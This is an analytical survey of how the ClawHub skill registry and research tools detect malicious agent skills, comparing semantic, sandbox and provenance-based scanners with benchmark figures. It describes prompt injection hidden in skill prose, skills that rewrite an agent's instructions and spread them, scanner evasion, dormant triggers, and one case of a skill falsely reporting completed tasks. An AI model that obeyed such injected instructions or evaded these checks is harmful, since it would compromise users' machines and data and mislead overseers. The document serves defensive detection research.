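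Koc and colleagues make a similar argument from ClawHub's records. The registry's three scanners rarely flag the same skills, which they attribute to the scanners examining different things. They conclude that a registry should weigh several kinds of evidence and show users the basis for each verdict, because a registry that relies on one scanner will miss whatever that scanner misses.

A registry that adds scanners also adds their false alarms, and a second scanner helps little if it fails on the same skills as the first. The case for using several detectors therefore depends on how the registry combines their results and how often they make the same mistakes.

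### ClawHub's pipeline

ClawHub runs a well-documented combination. OpenClaw described the first steps in February 2026, and OpenClaw added the later ones by June:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into a ZIP archive with a record of its publisher and version history, then computes a SHA-256 hash of the whole bundle.
2. It looks up the hash at VirusTotal. If Code Insight has already analysed that bundle, ClawHub receives the earlier result at once. Otherwise it uploads the bundle.
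3. About 70 antivirus engines and reputation services check the files and web addresses for known malware. Code Insight reads the package, starting from SKILL.md, and summarises what it would do.
4. ClawHub's static rules search the text and code for patterns such as dangerous commands, exposed passwords and untrusted download sources.
5. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines fixed checks with a language model. It looks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and mismatches between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour.
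6. ClawScan, an agent built on OpenAI's Codex, weighs all these results with the skill's provenance, metadata and moderation history. It issues the verdict and produces the Skill Card.

The bundle includes the publisher's record, so the same files posted from another account would have a different hash. The lookup saves work when VirusTotal already has the bundle on record, but it presumably can't match a copy posted under a new name.

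According to OpenClaw, ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's name, summary, permissions and contents fit together as a user would expect. Two of the cases that Koc and colleagues describe show how this differs from counting alerts. A skill that copies meeting notes to local files received SkillSpector's maximum risk score of 100, but ClawScan rated it clean because it disclosed what it did. ClawScan rated a Roku television controller suspicious, even though a known OpenClaw maintainer published it, because it included poorly disclosed ways to send it commands from outside.

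ClawScan also gives malicious verdicts to skills that no scanner flagged. These made up 50 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict on 31 May 2026. Koc and colleagues attribute those 50 verdicts to provenance, metadata and moderation history. The verdicts are good evidence for including provenance only if they were right. The dataset's labels are automated, so they can't establish that, or whether ClawScan is more accurate than the best single scanner.

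No component of this pipeline fully observes what an agent does when it runs a skill. Koc and colleagues consider sandbox testing the most accurate signal of risk but think it is difficult to provide for a whole registry. ClawHub therefore combines semantic analysis with provenance and largely leaves out behaviour.

### How the pipeline changed

In February, ClawHub automatically approved skills that Code Insight judged "benign", put warnings on "suspicious" ones and blocked downloads of "malicious" ones. It also began rescanning active skills every day. OpenClaw warned at the time that a skill could tell an agent in ordinary language to do something harmful without matching any virus signature.

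ClawHub soon added its own reviewer. On 20 February, a review published by ClawHub (2026) used GPT-5-mini to assess a security tool called SecureClaw. The review found SecureClaw broadly consistent with its purpose, but rated it suspicious because the tool changed the agent's configuration in ways that persisted after removal. *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 3 June that SkillSpector and Skill Cards had joined the process. GPT-5.5 produced almost all the verdicts in the dataset from that period.

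The most recent version documented by OpenClaw adds A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab that looks for vulnerability patterns in a skill's instructions.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | VirusTotal with Code Insight | VirusTotal, static rules, SkillSpector | The June checks plus A.I.G |
| What sets the verdict | Code Insight | ClawScan | ClawScan |
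| When the first scan runs | After publication | Before the skill appears | Before the skill appears |
| Labels | Benign, suspicious, malicious | Clean, suspicious, malicious | Pass, review, warn, malicious |

Findings from SkillSpector and A.I.G are only advisory input to ClawScan, and OpenClaw says a static rule match doesn't block installation either. ClawHub describes VirusTotal's results as "telemetry" that doesn't replace ClawHub's own analysis. The registry now gathers more kinds of evidence than it did in February, but the final verdict still depends on one language model.

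A severe finding can lead to a moderation hold. According to OpenClaw, a hold may hide the skill from public view, and the publisher's later releases may start out hidden until someone reviews the problem. ClawHub can also quarantine or revoke a listing, or ban the account. Owners may still see the diagnostics for a hidden skill, and OpenClaw lets them request another scan and, in some cases, appeal. The registry can lift a hold once it confirms a false positive.

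### What a second detector adds

The simplest ways to combine two detectors are to flag a skill when either one does, or only when both do. Suppose detector A catches 90% of malicious skills and flags 10% of harmless ones, while detector B catches 60% and flags 5%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that B is equally likely to miss a malicious skill whether or not A missed it, and equally likely to flag a harmless one whether or not A flagged it.

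Flagging on either gives:

- true positive rate = 1 − (0.10 × 0.40) = 96%
- false positive rate = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%

Flagging only on both gives:

- true positive rate = 0.90 × 0.60 = 54%
- false positive rate = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

In a registry of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, the "either" rule would catch 96 malicious skills but also flag about 1,436 harmless ones. The "both" rule would flag only about 50 harmless skills but catch only 54 malicious ones. A registry might reasonably use the "either" rule to choose skills for closer inspection and the "both" rule to block skills automatically.

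Real detectors often make the same mistakes. If they miss malicious skills at rates m₁ and m₂, the chance that both miss the same one is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if the misses are independent and rises as they coincide. The same formula gives the chance that both flag a harmless skill, with the false positive rates in place of m₁ and m₂. The table compares independent errors with a correlation of 0.3 and with the greatest possible overlap, using the same 1% prevalence.

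| Rule | Errors | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| B alone | | 60% | 5% | 11% |
| Either | Independent | 96% | 14.5% | 6% |
| Either | Correlation 0.3 | 91.6% | 12.5% | 7% |
| Either | Greatest overlap | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Both | Independent | 54% | 0.5% | 52% |
| Both | Correlation 0.3 | 58% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Both | Greatest overlap | 60% | 5% | 11% |

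When the detectors overlap as much as possible, the "either" rule performs exactly like A and the "both" rule exactly like B, so running the second detector gains nothing. Even at a correlation of 0.3, the "either" rule misses nearly three quarters of the extra malicious skills it would otherwise catch, and the "both" rule's false positive rate is five times as high.

Supporters of layered detection hope that each detector will be strongest where the other is weak. If one detector caught every malicious skill that the other missed, flagging any skill that either detector flags would catch them all. The low overlap between ClawHub's scanners is encouraging but not conclusive. Only 206 of the 67,453 skills in the dataset had a malicious verdict, so the overlap mostly reflects how the scanners treat other skills. The scanners could disagree about those and still miss the same attacks.

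Different scanners may miss some of the same malicious skills. Code Insight, SkillSpector and ClawScan all use language models to read text that the attacker may have written, so one misleading description could affect all of them. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between SkillSpector and ClawScan may come from this shared mechanism. Unit 42 also found a malicious skill that got past both VirusTotal and ClawScan with a single form of evasion.

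### Cheap checks first

A cascade applies the "both" rule in sequence. If A runs first in the example above, B examines only the 1,080 skills that A flagged instead of all 10,000, and the final flags are the same as if both had examined every skill. However, later checks cannot catch a malicious skill that the first one cleared.

*SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) presents a three-layer cascade. The first layer uses about 60 text patterns, a structural analysis of the code and simple facts about the skill, such as whether its name resembles that of a popular one. It scores each skill's risk from 0 to 1 and passes any skill below 0.3 as safe.

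In the second layer, a language model answers four separate questions about each remaining skill and gives each a risk score from 0 to 1:

- Do the instructions depart from the stated purpose? (a)
- Does the skill request permissions that its purpose doesn't require? (b)
- Does it conceal actions or bypass safety checks? (c)
- Do its scripts and commands conflict with SKILL.md? (d)

The combined score is

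R = 0.35a + 0.25b + 0.25c + 0.15d,

and a skill needs at least 0.4 to reach the third layer. A skill with the maximum score on one question and zero on the others would therefore pass, since no single question can contribute more than 0.35. Averaging prevents one doubtful answer from condemning a skill, but it can also dilute one piece of strong evidence. Hou and Yang suggest escalating a skill only when at least one question produces a strong signal. Their aim is to reduce false alarms on cryptocurrency wallets, which can look mildly suspicious on several questions at once.

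The third layer is a jury of three models from different companies. If they agree, their verdict is final. If they disagree, they read one another's evidence and vote again, and two votes for "malicious" are then enough to classify the skill as malicious. If only one juror still votes "malicious", SkillSieve treats the skill as malicious and sends it to a person for review.

On 390 skills from ClawHub and other collections, each layer reduced the false alarms:

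| After | Malicious skills caught, of 55 | Harmless skills flagged, of 335 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 55 | 106 | 34% |
| Layer 2 | 55 | 28 | 66% |
| Layer 3 | 52 | 5 | 91% |

The first layer's perfect detection rate may not hold for new attacks. Hou and Yang chose the threshold of 0.3 because the lowest-scoring malicious skill in this same collection had scored 0.35. An unfamiliar attack could score below the threshold and never reach the later layers. They also tried a trained classifier for the first layer, which reached an F1 of 0.92 on an ordinary held-out sample but only 0.67 on skills by authors absent from its training data. That result concerns a different model, but it suggests that a detector tuned on known attackers may do much worse with new ones.

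SkillSieve's jury shows how correlated errors can limit a vote. A skill is cleared at this stage only if all three models classify it as safe, so all three must have cleared the three malicious skills that the jury missed, either at first or after the debate. If three independent judges each missed 10% of malicious skills, they would all miss the same one about once in 1,000 cases, but here it happened three times in 55. The human-review rule did stop one malicious skill, a web scraper that a simple majority would have cleared.

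For cost, let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the price of each layer, p₂ the share of skills that reach the second and p₃ the share of those that reach the third. The expected cost per skill is

c₁ + p₂(c₂ + p₃c₃).

The first layer runs locally at almost no cost. When Hou and Yang applied it to 49,592 ClawHub skills, it passed 86% of them and left 6,871 for the later layers. They estimate that the language models cost about $0.04 for each escalated skill, so the average over the whole archive is 0.14 × $0.04, or roughly $0.006 per skill.

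A test on 52 packages for Feishu, a workplace messaging platform, shows why the later layers are useful. The first layer flagged 14 packages, and the second cleared 13 of them. One of the 13 was an email skill whose documentation quoted a prompt injection as an example of what the agent should block. The pattern rule had matched the quotation, but the language model identified it as an example.

SkillSieve never runs a skill, so its layers are all weak against harmful content that appears only at runtime. A cascade can instead end by running the skill in a sandbox, as in the study of 98,380 skills by Liu and colleagues.

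### Adding sandbox evidence

Truong-Le and colleagues built a hybrid system that includes a sandbox in which an agent records the dangerous actions it refuses to take. A static layer first searches the skill with general malware rules. The researchers started with 115,209 rules, removed duplicates and unusable ones, and kept 58,674. A match is evidence to investigate and can't produce a verdict by itself.

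A group of language-model agents then analyzes the skill alongside the static findings and the sandbox record. A planner assigns questions to worker agents, which can also search published threat reports. An evaluator assesses their answers, cites evidence from the files or the run, and either gives a verdict or triggers another round. After three inconclusive rounds, the case goes to a person, although none of the test skills required this.

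Truong-Le and colleagues tested the value of sandbox evidence on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. On the same skills, they also tested two more versions of their own system and existing scanners, including OSS-Detect-Backdoor, Microsoft's scanner for open-source packages, and YARA, a general tool for matching patterns in files. They had set the detection thresholds on a separate collection.

| Method | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 | F1 |
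|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 | 0.42 |
| YARA | 73 | 49 | 0.72 |
| Cisco's scanner | 73 | 33 | 0.79 |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 | 0.72 |
| Hybrid, skill's files only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Hybrid, files and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Hybrid, files and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Hybrid, all evidence | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

The full hybrid caught as many malicious skills as Cisco's scanner did with a language model, and flagged one eighth as many harmless ones. But Cisco's scanner used a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, while the hybrid used one with 122 billion for planning and final verdicts. This comparison can't separate the benefit of combining evidence from the benefit of better models.

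The four versions of the hybrid are easier to compare because they used the same models to evaluate the evidence. Their results show that more evidence can make an evaluator's verdicts worse. Adding static findings to the files reduced the number of malicious skills caught from 54 to 28. The static rules came from ordinary malware detection, so they may have found little in malicious prose, and the evaluator may have treated the lack of findings as evidence that a skill was safe.

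When sandbox evidence was present, adding static findings produced five more detections without losing any or creating new false alarms. Five skills are limited evidence that static findings help. If the findings had no real effect and each changed verdict was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all five would still go in the same direction about one time in 16. Truong-Le and colleagues also ran each skill in the sandbox only once, so another run might have produced different evidence.

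A judge can mishandle the evidence it receives, as one false alarm shows. A skill called research-lookup used an API key for its normal work and told users to install a vendor's program with a command that downloads and runs a script. Its sandbox score was 27.5, below the threshold of 35. The system described the installation command as harmless in one finding but treated the command and the key as signs of an attack in others. It had gathered the facts needed to clear the skill but failed to reconcile them, and its final verdict was malware with a score of 92.

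This hybrid supplies the behavioural evidence that ClawHub's pipeline lacks, but it does not assess the publisher or the repository. Truong-Le and colleagues call their method "provenance-aware" because it records which file or log each finding came from. Their results therefore support combining semantic and behavioural analysis, but do not show how much assessing the publisher and repository would add.

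### Reading 100 skills and running ten

In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) combined reading skills with running them, in two stages. They collected 100 skills from ClawHub and classified 78 as malicious and 22 as harmless. In the first stage, a language model checked each skill for seven kinds of problem, including command injection, unsafe file operations and privilege abuse. It also scored broader risks, such as how sensitive the skill's data was and whether its actions could be undone.

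A skill reached the second stage only if the language model had flagged it and either VirusTotal or ClawScan had found it suspicious. The researchers ran ten such skills in a sandbox with both ordinary and adversarial requests. The system changed a verdict from "suspicious" to "malicious" only if the log contained a specific harmful action attributable to the skill.

Hossain and colleagues report that the first stage flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the 22 harmless ones. VirusTotal flagged about one in five of the malicious skills, and ClawScan fewer than two in five. The researchers present these results as evidence that scanners need to understand instructions as well as code.

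The labels make that result hard to interpret. The researchers call the 78 skills confirmed malicious, but they also say they collected skills that ClawHub's own review system labelled malicious, suspicious and benign. Some of the problems they describe are vulnerabilities. One skill for the social network Xiaohongshu, for instance, stored users' text in the agent's memory without checking it. That could let an attacker influence later sessions, but it doesn't show that the skill's author intended harm.

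The choice of judge also changed the outcome. With four different language models as the judge, the system called 95%, 78%, 43% and 35% of the skills vulnerable. If these figures refer to the same 100 skills, the first model must have flagged at least 17 of the 22 harmless ones, so the perfect score can't hold for every judge. Hossain and colleagues recommend using several models together.

The sandbox runs provide more concrete evidence. One skill, called "update", was supposed to check for new versions of other skills. When the researchers asked for a routine version check, the agent tried to install an unrelated trading program and failed only because it lacked administrator rights. The Xiaohongshu case is weaker evidence because the researchers had sent the agent adversarial requests before it overwrote the skill's instructions and scheduled ten repeating jobs. The log shows that somebody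 could misuse the skill, but not whether its author intended that.

The sandbox received only skills that two other checks had flagged, so it could confirm a suspicion but couldn't find an attack that both had missed. Some of the confirmations also needed care. A browser-control skill couldn't run because its main program was missing, yet all ten of its tasks reported success. An automated system that accepted those reports would have counted them as ten completed tests.

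## Which malicious skills each approach misses

Advocates of the three approaches disagree first about how many malicious skills each one misses and whether all three miss the same ones. A single true positive rate can't settle this because detection can vary widely by type of attack. In one test, the same scanner caught more than 99% of one type and less than 10% of another.

### Attacks in code and attacks in prose

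*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills. Of these, 703 came from public registries and 27 from the test suites of existing tools. A language model wrote the other 3,214 by building attacks into harmless skills, and each of these entered the collection only after a sandbox run produced evidence of the attack.

The harmful part of a skill could be in its code, in its prose or split between the two. The table gives true positive rates for the three configurations with the best overall F1 and for one that uses only rules.

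| Scanner | Attacks in code | Attacks in prose | Split attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, rules and language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco, rules and language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

All four detectors did worst on prose attacks, though by very different amounts. *MalSkillBench* says in its abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection, which doesn't match these results. Sentry caught nearly all the prose attacks and more than 91% of every type of harmful behaviour in the collection, but it also raised many false alarms.

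AI-Infra-Guard, which ClawHub now uses under the name A.I.G, caught only 35.8% of skills that made the agent give biased or false answers, and Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 32.1%. Guo and colleagues point out that legitimate skills also contain instructions about what role the agent should take and how it should respond. The scanner has to determine whether those instructions serve the advertised task.

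In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a detector without a language model to find out where such tools fail. It looks for suspicious patterns, unusual statistics, flows of sensitive data, odd combinations of software libraries and mismatches with the skill's description. They tested it on 266 malicious skills they had made, covering 16 types of attack. The detector caught 93% of the skills that stole data but only 28% of those that ran a remote script. It caught none of the 11 that destroyed files or permissions on the user's machine, because a command that deletes a folder looks the same in a legitimate cleanup tool.

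It also caught 5 of 12 prompt injections, but those five contained code blocks that matched its patterns. On this evidence, rules detect the code that accompanies a harmful instruction, not the instruction itself. However, the counts are small, and a detector that catches 24% of destructive skills would still miss all 11 about one time in twenty.

Running a destructive skill should reveal which files it deletes, provided the agent carries out the deletion. Chen and colleagues ran malicious skills in a sandbox containing decoy credentials. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked a decoy in 1 of 150 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236. These aren't detection rates, because not every attack was designed to steal credentials and the models received different sets of skills. But a sandbox that raised an alarm only when a credential leaked would rarely have raised one, especially with Claude, the more cautious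 agent.

Some prose attacks have no immediate effect outside the conversation. Truong-Le and colleagues describe earlier research on Dependency Steering, in which a skill leads a coding agent to recommend software packages chosen by the attacker. Guo and colleagues had to use a language model to confirm their prose attacks because the attacks left no trace in the system calls. A monitor that records only files, processes and network traffic could miss a false answer or a bad recommendation.

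### How the choice of samples changes the ranking

Real attacks have been much less varied than the generated ones. Of the 703 skills from registries, 609 delivered malware, usually by telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, as in ClawHavoc. Two accounts had published 569 of them. Only 12 skills attacked the agent's goals, identity or instructions. One rewrote the agent's stated purpose and told it to spread the new instructions to other agents.

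VirusTotal's true positive rate was 87.9% on the real skills but 21.6% on the full collection. It caught 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware, but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials and 1 of the 15 that sought higher privileges. AI-Infra-Guard's rate was higher on the full collection (86.6%) than on the real skills (74.0%). Many of the real skills contained little more than a short description and the name of a fake package, so its language model had little to assess.

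A registry working out what would have stopped last winter's attacks should give more weight to the sample of real malware. The generated skills are a better guide to what attackers could do next, although they all came from one language model. Even the figure for real malware probably overstates how well VirusTotal performs, because the researchers found these skills through public reports and antivirus companies had already had time to add them to their databases.

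*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 public sources and also found that each emphasised different attacks. Of the 4,983 malicious skills that could be classified by type, 3,320 executed or delivered harmful code, and 2,755 of those came from a single source, SkillTrustBench. Reuse also made the evidence look broader than it was, because the 7,539 distinct malicious skills belonged to only 4,588 groups with similar structures. A scanner tested on all of them would often be checking a variation of a skill it had already checked. In 34 cases, a skill was labelled malicious in one source and benign in another.

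The researchers then trained three text classifiers and tested them on skills from sources not in the training data. The best one still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills. Its overall score fell sharply, mostly because it also flagged unfamiliar harmless skills. High coverage on new data can therefore result from flagging anything unfamiliar.

### Harm from several skills together

All these tests examine skills one at a time. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) defines a composite vulnerability as a weakness that arises when two or more skills interact, even though each is harmless or low-risk by itself. In its example, a backup skill leaves credentials in a shared cache, and a debugging skill exposes the cache's contents. An attacker who controls a web page that the agent reads can get the agent to use the first skill and then the second.

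Neither skill in this example is malicious, because neither author meant harm. But an attacker could write skills to work together. ColluSkill, a study cited by Wang, Liu and colleagues, reports that such combinations can get past scanners that inspect skills individually.

Checking every combination of skills isn't practical. The 67,453 ClawHub skills studied by Koc and colleagues form about 2.3 billion pairs, and far more groups of three. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each skill two kinds of label. One kind describes risky output, such as credentials or unchecked text from outside, and the other describes sensitive input, such as text that the skill will run as a command. Nine rules specify which outputs are dangerous with which inputs. For example, a skill that outputs credentials is a risk when combined with one that sends its input over the network.

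The researchers applied SkillProbe to the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and found that 499 had at least one of the nine risks. They drew a network with 75,373 links between those 499 skills, which they call a "risk highway", and argue that harm could cascade through the whole group.

The network links any two skills that share a type of risk, even if neither produces anything the other would use, so the number of links rises roughly with the square of the number of skills. "Fact poisoning", for example, accounts for 28,441 links, exactly the number of pairs among 239 skills. Nobody ran those pairs to see whether they caused harm, so the network doesn't show that they do. The 499 skills are better understood as candidates for testing.

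*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) uses a simpler check for ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. An honest note-taking skill and an honest email skill could together match this rule, so this check, too, identifies what could go wrong rather than what an attacker has done. To measure coverage, researchers would need to install groups of skills in one sandbox and count both the predicted attacks that worked and any that nobody had predicted.

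### Coverage by kind of attack

| Kind of attack | Semantic analysis | Behavioural analysis | Provenance analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware in a bundled script | Catches most of it. The three best scanners in *MalSkillBench* caught at least 96% of attacks in code. | Catches it if the script runs and has what it needs. The sandbox built by Ji and colleagues missed attacks that needed a live server or account. | Catches known publishers and copies. NVIDIA warns that a valid signature doesn't prove a skill is safe. |
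| Harmful instructions in prose | Depends on the scanner. The rates for four configurations in *MalSkillBench* ranged from 19% to 98%. | Catches harmful actions but can miss false answers. Prose attacks in *MalSkillBench* left no system-call evidence. | Doesn't assess the prose. Metere's signed levels rely on a reviewer to do so. |
| Instructions fetched later | Can find the link but not the content behind it. The detector by Chen and colleagues caught 28% of skills that ran a remote script. | Catches what arrives during the test. Ji and colleagues test new instruction files in the same session, but can't test what a server sends later. | Misses it. The signature that NVIDIA uses covers the skill's folder, not its downloads. |
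| Dormant triggers | Can find a condition written in the files, but how often is unclear. Chen and colleagues didn't test time bombs separately. | Often misses them. Most of the unconfirmed candidates that Liu and colleagues sampled had triggers the sandbox hadn't activated. | Works despite the trigger if the publisher is known. Liu and colleagues traced 54.1% of their confirmed cases to one actor. |
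| Compromised publisher | Can catch a harmful change whoever published it. Koc and colleagues report a suspicious verdict on a known maintainer's skill. | Can catch new harmful effects. The comparison by Li and colleagues, with and without the skill, doesn't depend on its publisher. | Can make the attack look legitimate. SLSA confirmed that malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations. |
| Harm only from several skills together | Misses it when scanning skills singly. *SkillProbe* identifies possible combinations, not demonstrated attacks. | Misses it if the sandbox enables one skill at a time, as the one by Lan and Xiao does. | Misses it if every author is honest, as in the example from *Scan Before You Install*. |

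The table supports combining the approaches for most kinds of attack, because where one is weak, there is reason to expect another to do better. Combining them helps least against the attack in the last row, a pair of skills that is harmful only together, because all three approaches check each skill separately and would pass both.

Many of the table cells are inferred from how a method works rather than from a measured rate. The two large studies of ClawHub's own scanners give some idea of how accurate these inferences are in a working registry.

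### Disagreement between ClawHub's scanners

Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, ClawHub's static rules and NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged the same 468 skills, or 0.69% of the whole set.

| Scanner | All skills | Skills with a suspicious verdict | Skills with a malicious verdict |
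|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static rules | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |
| No scanner | 47.2% | 20.9% | 24.3% |

Each percentage is the share of skills in that column that the scanner flagged, and the last row covers skills that no scanner flagged. The verdicts come from ClawScan.

SkillSpector flagged nearly half the registry, which explains much of the disagreement. Of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged, SkillSpector flagged 26,527. VirusTotal and SkillSpector agreed on 9.4% of the skills that either flagged, but VirusTotal flagged so few that this figure could not have exceeded 15.9%. SkillSpector flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal did, so the two scanners overlap more than the 9.4% figure suggests, but only slightly more than chance would predict.

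Koc and colleagues attribute the reversal between suspicious and malicious verdicts to the scanners' different targets. VirusTotal looks for known malware, while SkillSpector looks for risky instructions. This explanation fits the MalSkillBench results, where VirusTotal recognised delivered malware and little else.

The three scanners complemented each other much less on malicious verdicts than their overall disagreement suggests. At least one had flagged 156 of the 206 skills, and VirusTotal alone had flagged 150. Based on the published shares, the static rules added four and SkillSpector two.

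These figures don't measure how many malicious skills each scanner catches, because the labels are the verdicts of the registry's own model, ClawScan, which is given the scanners' results beforehand. If ClawScan's verdicts tend to follow VirusTotal's malware reports, VirusTotal will score well on malicious verdicts whether or not its reports are right. A malicious skill that got past the whole pipeline would be labelled clean, so the study wouldn't count it as a miss for any scanner.

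The malicious label also covers some skills that weren't built to harm their users. One of the 206 is a browser tool that openly offers to get around websites' bot defences. Koc and colleagues compare it to unwanted software that a registry may refuse to distribute even if the person installing it isn't the victim.

SkillSpector's 6.8% may also be too low because the study counts a missing result as no flag, and SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills. Some of the malicious skills it appears to have missed could be among them. The 81.9% and 0.69% figures are more reliable, since they compare the scanners with each other and don't depend on ClawScan's verdicts.

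### An audit with human labels

For *After the Party* (September 2026), Xiong and Zhang had people label a sample of ClawHub skills. They kept only skills whose June 2026 version matched an archive from 20 March, file by file, so that the reviewers would read exactly the files the scanners had assessed. Of 61,990 skills with results from all three scanners, 276 met this condition. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of these, and none had flagged the other 154.

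The researchers sampled 80 flagged and 100 unflagged skills. Two reviewers with five and seven years' experience labelled them without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the 180 skills needed a flag. The researchers then weighted each sampled skill by the number of similar skills it represented in the pool of 276.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
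|---|---|---|
| LLM scanner | 61.06% | 52.86–70.17% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 19.44–31.08% |
| Static rules | 21.67% | 16.53–27.27% |

Sensitivity here is the share of skills needing a flag that the scanner flagged. Reviewers judged that 24.16% by weight of the skills no scanner had flagged needed a flag, or about 37 of the 154.

The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills should have been flagged. The LLM scanner caught about 65 of these, and all three scanners together caught about 70. Although the scanners in this audit often disagreed, as they did in the earlier study, VirusTotal and the static rules added only about five skills to what the LLM scanner caught.

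In this audit, "needs a flag" is a much broader category than "malicious". The reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should review, for example about privacy or money. Powerful capabilities alone didn't justify a flag, but the skill's author didn't have to intend harm. About 39% of the pool met this standard, several times Koi's highest estimate of the malicious share of ClawHub. VirusTotal is designed to find malware, so its 25% detection rate in this audit doesn't mean it misses three quarters of malicious skills.

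The rates also describe only the pool of 276 skills, which excludes every skill published or updated after 20 March. The registry grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 between that date and the June snapshot. Skills left unchanged for three months may differ from the rest in their faults and in how easily scanners find those faults. The audit is still better evidence than ClawScan's labels that all the scanners can miss the same skill, because the audit's reviewers didn't see the scanners' results.

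### What nobody has measured

No independent test has measured how many malicious skills provenance analysis catches. MalSkillBench and the human audit tested scanners that examine a skill's files. ClawScan based 50 malicious verdicts on provenance and other context, but there are no published human labels to check them against.

The 703 real malicious skills in MalSkillBench came from 50 publishers. If a registry had confirmed the first malicious skill from each publisher and immediately inspected everything else from that account, it would have caught at most 653 skills (93%) and missed the first one from each account. The 93% is generous because the researchers deliberately searched for other skills by known attackers, which made repeat publishers more common in the collection. The main ClawHavoc account also posted its skills within about three days, which would have left little time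 to confirm the first one before the rest appeared.

The published rates for the behavioural detectors RSA, SkillSentry and SkillDetonate all come from their developers. SkillSentry's developers tested it on MalSkillBench, but the generated skills in that benchmark had all passed a sandbox check for malicious behaviour. This check excludes most skills with dormant triggers, which favours detectors that run skills. An independent test would need malicious skills whose labels don't depend on a sandbox, including some with trigger conditions that the detector's developers haven't seen.

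Evaluators could test provenance-based detection by replaying a registry's history. Reviewers would first label skills by their content and behaviour, without knowing who published them. The detector would then receive only the evidence of each skill's origin available on the day it was published, such as the account's age and record, the skill's repository, earlier copies and any signatures. Evaluators would include skills from hijacked accounts and honest newcomers, and score an attacker's first skill separately from later ones.

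Such a test needs deleted skills and old account records, which outsiders can no longer easily obtain. Xiong and Zhang report that the public repository of ClawHub's published skill files became inaccessible between March and June 2026. The registry itself is probably best placed to run the test.

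## How many harmless skills each approach flags

A scanner can reach a high true positive rate just by flagging much of a registry, so that rate has to be weighed against its false positive rate. Without reliable labels, registries can only count flags, and the published counts differ widely.

### Why the published figures differ

Holzbauer and colleagues found that marketplace scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. They also cite a study by the security company Snyk that found critical flaws in 13.4% of 3,984 skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports vulnerabilities in 26.1% of skills, while Liu and colleagues confirmed only 0.16% as malicious.

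Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. The 26.1% and 0.16% figures both come from skills on skills.rest and skillsmp.com, so the registry can't explain why one is about 160 times the other. The higher figure includes weaknesses that a careless author could introduce. Scanner error explains little of the gap, because 86.7% of the flags in *Agent Skills in the Wild* were correct in a validation test, and applying that precision to the whole sample would lower 26.1% only to about 23%. The severity threshold also matters. Snyk's figure rises from 13.4% to 36.8% when it includes lesser problems such as passwords left in the code.

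Marketplaces flag different shares of skills mostly because they use different scanners. Holzbauer and colleagues ran the same two scanners on skills from ClawHub and Skills.sh. Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7% on ClawHub and 14.0% on Skills.sh, and an analyser based on GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8% and 27.3%. For the same scanner, the rates on the two marketplaces differed by a factor of 1.4 at most. On Skills.sh alone, the rate ranged from 3.79% to 27.3% depending on the scanner, a factor of seven. ClawHub's own language-model scanner had the highest rate of any single scanner, at 41.93%.

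Flag rates also vary by date. VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills that Holzbauer and colleagues collected in March 2026, but about 8% of those in Xiong and Zhang's June snapshot. Between the two dates, the registry more than tripled in size and changed its scanning, so the drop has several possible causes.

Five scanners each examined the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 6,032 of those had a flag from only one scanner, and all five flagged just 33. For each of the 6,032, either the scanner that raised the flag or the other four were wrong, unless they were looking for different problems, as they probably were in many cases. Most flags on ClawHub are also milder than "malicious". In Xiong and Zhang's data, the language-model scanner rated 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

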